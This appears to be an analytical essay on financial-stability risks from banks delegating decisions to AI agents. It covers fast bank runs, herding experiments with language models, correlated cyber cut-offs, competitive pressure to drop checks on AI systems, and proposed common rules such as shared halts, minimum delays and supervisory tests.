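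Trading halts give people time to think, but their results since then have been mixed. In March 2020 the market-wide halt stopped American share trading four times, and each time trading resumed without a collapse like that of 2010. But on 24 August 2015 there were almost 1,300 halts in individual shares and funds, which made it hard to price funds whose holdings had stopped trading. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and dropped them within a week, because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before the next halt locked them in.

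### Silicon Valley Bank and the speed of a run

Customers can also react to each other without any trading programs. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, held about $173 billion in deposits at the end of 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities and a plan to raise money. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day and that the bank expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that morning.

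By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $16.7 billion over ten days before it failed in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew their money unusually quickly because they knew each other, shared investors and mostly had deposits above the government's insurance limit. Phones and online banking let them do so within minutes. The customers didn't need AI, so the case is evidence that runs have become faster, but not that AI makes them faster.

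Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI will speed up crises further. When a shock hits, each institution must either stay or pull its money out, and if it expects the others to leave, it should leave first. People need time to gather information and guess what others will do, which gives a central bank a chance to step in, often over a weekend. AI systems could reach the same decision almost immediately, so a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours.

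In Danielsson and Uthemann's account, AI could also calm some shocks. Systems that judge a shock to be minor may hold their positions and steady the market, so small scares could become rarer, though crises could become more violent. Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to have their own AI systems and emergency lending that starts automatically. Their argument that faster decisions lead to faster runs is persuasive. How often AI systems would choose to run is still a guess, and depends partly on what their owners tell them to do. A company that told its treasury agent to move cash at the first sign of trouble might be acting prudently for itself, but it would add to the danger.

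### When protective actions collide

Suppose ten banks send payments through the same partner, and a warning service they all use reports suspicious traffic from it. If one bank cuts the partner off needlessly, it loses $1 million. If it waits during a real attack, it loses an extra $19 million. Under the rule for acting before a person can review the warning, its system should disconnect whenever the chance of an attack is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. The warning suggests a 10% chance, so all ten systems disconnect.

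Once all ten banks disconnect, the partner can't deliver anything, and banks expecting money through it don't receive their payments. A false alarm might now cost each bank $11 million, which raises the threshold for disconnecting to 11/(11 + 19), or about 37%. With only a 10% chance that the alarm was real, the banks should have stayed connected. Each bank calculated correctly, but used a false-alarm cost that was right only if the other nine stayed connected.

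The damage could then spread to banks' cash management, because a bank that has not received an expected payment may hold back its own payments. If every bank's agent were as cautious as the language model in Aldasoro and Desai's experiments, payments could stall even with enough money in the system.

People can cause the same problem. The Federal Reserve (2022) warns that uncertainty about a cyber incident may prompt runs on the victim's counterparties, its competitors or parts of its business that the attack did not affect. It cites the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, when American drivers rushed to petrol stations and made the shortage worse.

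Finance had a partial test in November 2023, when ransomware hit the American brokerage arm of the Chinese bank ICBC and other firms disconnected from it or sent their trades elsewhere. Reuters reported that the brokerage temporarily owed BNY $9 billion, far more than its own capital, until its parent supplied money. The wider system coped, but this was a single firm with a rich parent, and disconnecting from it may well have been right. A simultaneous cut-off can stop a real attack from spreading, but it is dangerous when firms act together on a weak or false signal.

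### Do language models follow the crowd?

The best evidence against these fears comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, in which Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 laboratory experiment. In the original experiment, 32 finance professionals traded an asset of unknown value. Each participant received an informative but fallible private signal and could see what earlier participants had done. Herding meant ignoring the signal to follow the trend.

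Hansen and Lee gave the same instructions to four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, and averaged the results. The models made rational decisions, defined as following their private information, 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They ignored their private information because of others' trades in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When the models did this, they traded against the trend.

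Copying earlier trades is sometimes better than following a private signal, because those trades can reveal what other people know. In one version of the experiment (Lee, 2026), the price adjusted too slowly to earlier trades, so copying them could be profitable, but the models often failed to do so. When Hansen and Lee told the models how to maximise profit, the models followed others when it was profitable, though they still favoured their private signals. A bank would probably give its trading agent similar guidance, so its agent may herd more than the main result suggests.

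The models were also sensitive to details that shouldn't have mattered. They did well when a green signal meant the asset was probably valuable and red meant it probably wasn't. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, the models gave very few rational responses.

The study's biggest limit for banks is its narrow definition of herding. Each participant had a separate signal. If ten banks' agents get the same warning from the same supplier, they will all act alike even if each ignores the others. Hansen and Lee say they leave such uniformity to future research and weren't trying to model a realistic market.

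Other experiments disagree about whether language models cause bubbles. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), most models kept prices close to what the asset was worth. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), models reproduced the habits of human investors, and some instructions made bubbles worse. But the first study also found less variety among models than among people, as did *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), which used older GPT models. Together with Ross and colleagues' results, this suggests that banks should worry more about agents separately reaching the same conclusion than about agents copying each other.

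Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, similarly argues that the danger depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms spread, connect and govern them. He hasn't yet fully tested this theoretical framework, but it identifies what a supervisor would need to measure.

### Would competition make banks drop their checks?

A bank might see all these dangers and still delegate too much because its rivals are doing so. Suppose two banks each decide whether to keep strong checks on their AI systems. Dropping the checks makes a bank faster and cheaper, so it wins customers from a rival that keeps them. If both banks drop the checks, neither gains customers and both run more risk.

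| | Bank B keeps its checks | Bank B drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A keeps its checks | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Bank A drops its checks | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps its checks, A does better by dropping its own, which gets it 4 instead of 3. If B drops its checks, A still does better by dropping its own too, which gets it 2 instead of 1. The same is true for B, so both drop their checks and get 2, although each would get 3 if both kept them. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promising each other to be careful doesn't solve it, because each bank gains by breaking the promise.

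These payoffs leave out any loss that falls only on the hasty bank when something fails. Real failures often cause such losses, as happened at Knight Capital. If dropping the checks adds an expected loss of c, a hasty bank gets 4 − c when its rival is careful and 2 − c when it isn't. Whenever c is more than 1, each bank does better by keeping its checks, whatever the other does. A 10% chance of losing 15 would be enough, since that makes c 1.5.

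Real banking therefore fits the dilemma best when customers notice speed, failures are rare or slow to appear, and someone else bears the losses. Instant lending at a shop checkout comes fairly close. The dilemma fits badly when a bank would bear most of a large and visible loss, such as when its treasury agent sends out billions by mistake. But banks act on their own estimates of c. If the true chance of failure is 10% and a bank that has never had a failure believes it is 2%, the bank will estimate c at 0.3 and drop its checks.

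The cost may also be lower for a bank that fails when others do. Customers can't leave for a safer rival if there isn't one, and a government is more likely to rescue several banks than one. Suppose c is 1.5 for a bank that drops its checks alone and 0.5 for each bank if both do. Each bank should then keep its checks if the other keeps them (a payoff of 3 against 2.5), but drop them if the other does (1.5 against 1). It is stable for both to keep their checks or for both to drop them, so the banks may only need a rule that assures each that the other will keep its checks.

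*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measures competition over speed in the stock market. It uses the London Stock Exchange's message records for 43 days in 2015, including orders that arrived too late. When a price becomes outdated, traders race to profit from it before somebody corrects it. Shares in the FTSE 100 index averaged about one race a minute each. The winner was typically ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume.

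Each race was worth very little, but a slightly slower firm got nothing, so every firm had reason to keep paying for faster equipment. The researchers estimated that eliminating the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. This shows that firms can keep buying speed long after it has stopped benefiting anyone else, though not that they give up safety to get it.

There is some evidence that requiring checks of every firm reduces the competitive pressure to skip them. Before the market access rule, some American brokers let customers' orders go to exchanges without checking them first, partly because checks took time. Once every broker had to run the checks, careful brokers no longer lost business to rivals that skipped them.

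### What would have to go wrong for a catastrophe

A catastrophe here means that households and businesses in a large economy couldn't make or receive payments for weeks, or that many banks failed together. An hour of turmoil in the markets wouldn't count. The table sets out a chain of events through which banks' use of AI could lead to a catastrophe.

| Step | What has been observed | What is conjecture |
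|---|---|---|
| Many banks let similar systems act without approval | Nearly half of surveyed British firms have agents that act within set rules | That banks will give many agents power over payments or shutdowns |
| One fault, attack or false warning reaches them together | The CrowdStrike and Google Cloud outages | A shared error in judgement at many banks |
| The systems react alike and make the problem worse | The flash crash; simulations with language models | The same spiral in payments between banks |
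| People can't stop it in time | Silicon Valley Bank lost a quarter of its deposits in a day | A run by AI agents that outpaces the central bank |
| The harm lasts after the systems stop | The 2008 crisis, which people caused | Lasting harm from banks' own AI systems |

Every step except the last has some precedent, but they have never all happened in one event. The flash crash was largely over within half an hour. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, American authorities guaranteed its deposits and offered other banks emergency loans. A central bank can lend to solvent banks that are short of cash, and banks can reverse mistaken entries in their own books.

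None of that helps if an attacker has destroyed the books, which makes the cyber version of the chain more worrying than the trading version. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, discussed cyber risk in a letter to the G20 countries that the Board published on 31 August 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) reports that he called it the most immediate concern from frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, because they could change the speed, scale and economics of attacks.

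Bailey told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*. He also wants them to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines. Bailey has access to confidential information, but he gives no probability in the letter. The letter is also mainly about what attackers might do with AI, whereas the danger from delegation is that banks' automatic defences could turn a limited attack into a wider shutdown.

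A serious disruption lasting hours or days is therefore plausible, and parts of one have already happened. It would become a catastrophe only if recovery also failed at many banks at once. That is possible, particularly after a destructive attack, but there is little evidence for it and no credible estimate of its likelihood. The risk from banks' own AI systems is probably small today because so few agents can move money yet. Future risk will depend on how much authority banks give them.

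### Common rules that could break the chain

A shared halt would help most when banks' reactions amplify each other. Stopping all payments would be far too harsh, since people would still need to buy food. Banks could instead agree to limit large payments to a partner after a warning about it, and to cut it off only when the central bank or the payment system's operator confirms the danger. A bank with its own evidence of an intrusion should still be free to disconnect at once.

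Minimum delays remove the reward for being slightly faster. Some exchanges hold incoming orders for a fraction of a second. Singapore also requires all banks to impose a twelve-hour wait after a customer activates a security token, so no bank loses customers by making them wait. Delays on withdrawals are riskier. American money market funds could once block withdrawals when their liquid assets fell below a set level, and in March 2020 investors appear to have left early to avoid being trapped. The SEC abolished those blocks in 2023.

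Limits on suppliers have to come from the authorities, because one bank can't see how many others depend on the same supplier. The Financial Stability Board asks each firm to manage concentration among its AI suppliers, but ten firms could each do that carefully and still all choose the same backup supplier. The EU now directly supervises the technology suppliers it considers critical to finance. An authority could go further and cap the share of a country's payments that may depend on one model. That would reduce the damage from an outage, but it would do less to reduce shared mistakes, because models from different developers often give the same wrong answers.

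Joint exercises are the cheapest of these measures and could supply the missing evidence. The Bank of England has already run a cyber exercise in which firms provided data and attended workshops on how they would respond. It then analysed the operational and financial effects and the damage to confidence. The researcher Sophia Kazinnik calls for updated stress tests and better ways to measure how AI systems behave in practice (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025).

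A supervisor could send the same false warning to every bank's system in test mode and count how many cut off the same partner within a minute. If two out of ten did, the banks could probably keep their current settings. If nine did, the supervisor would have found a weakness that no bank could have discovered alone, and could ask some of them to wait for a person's approval.
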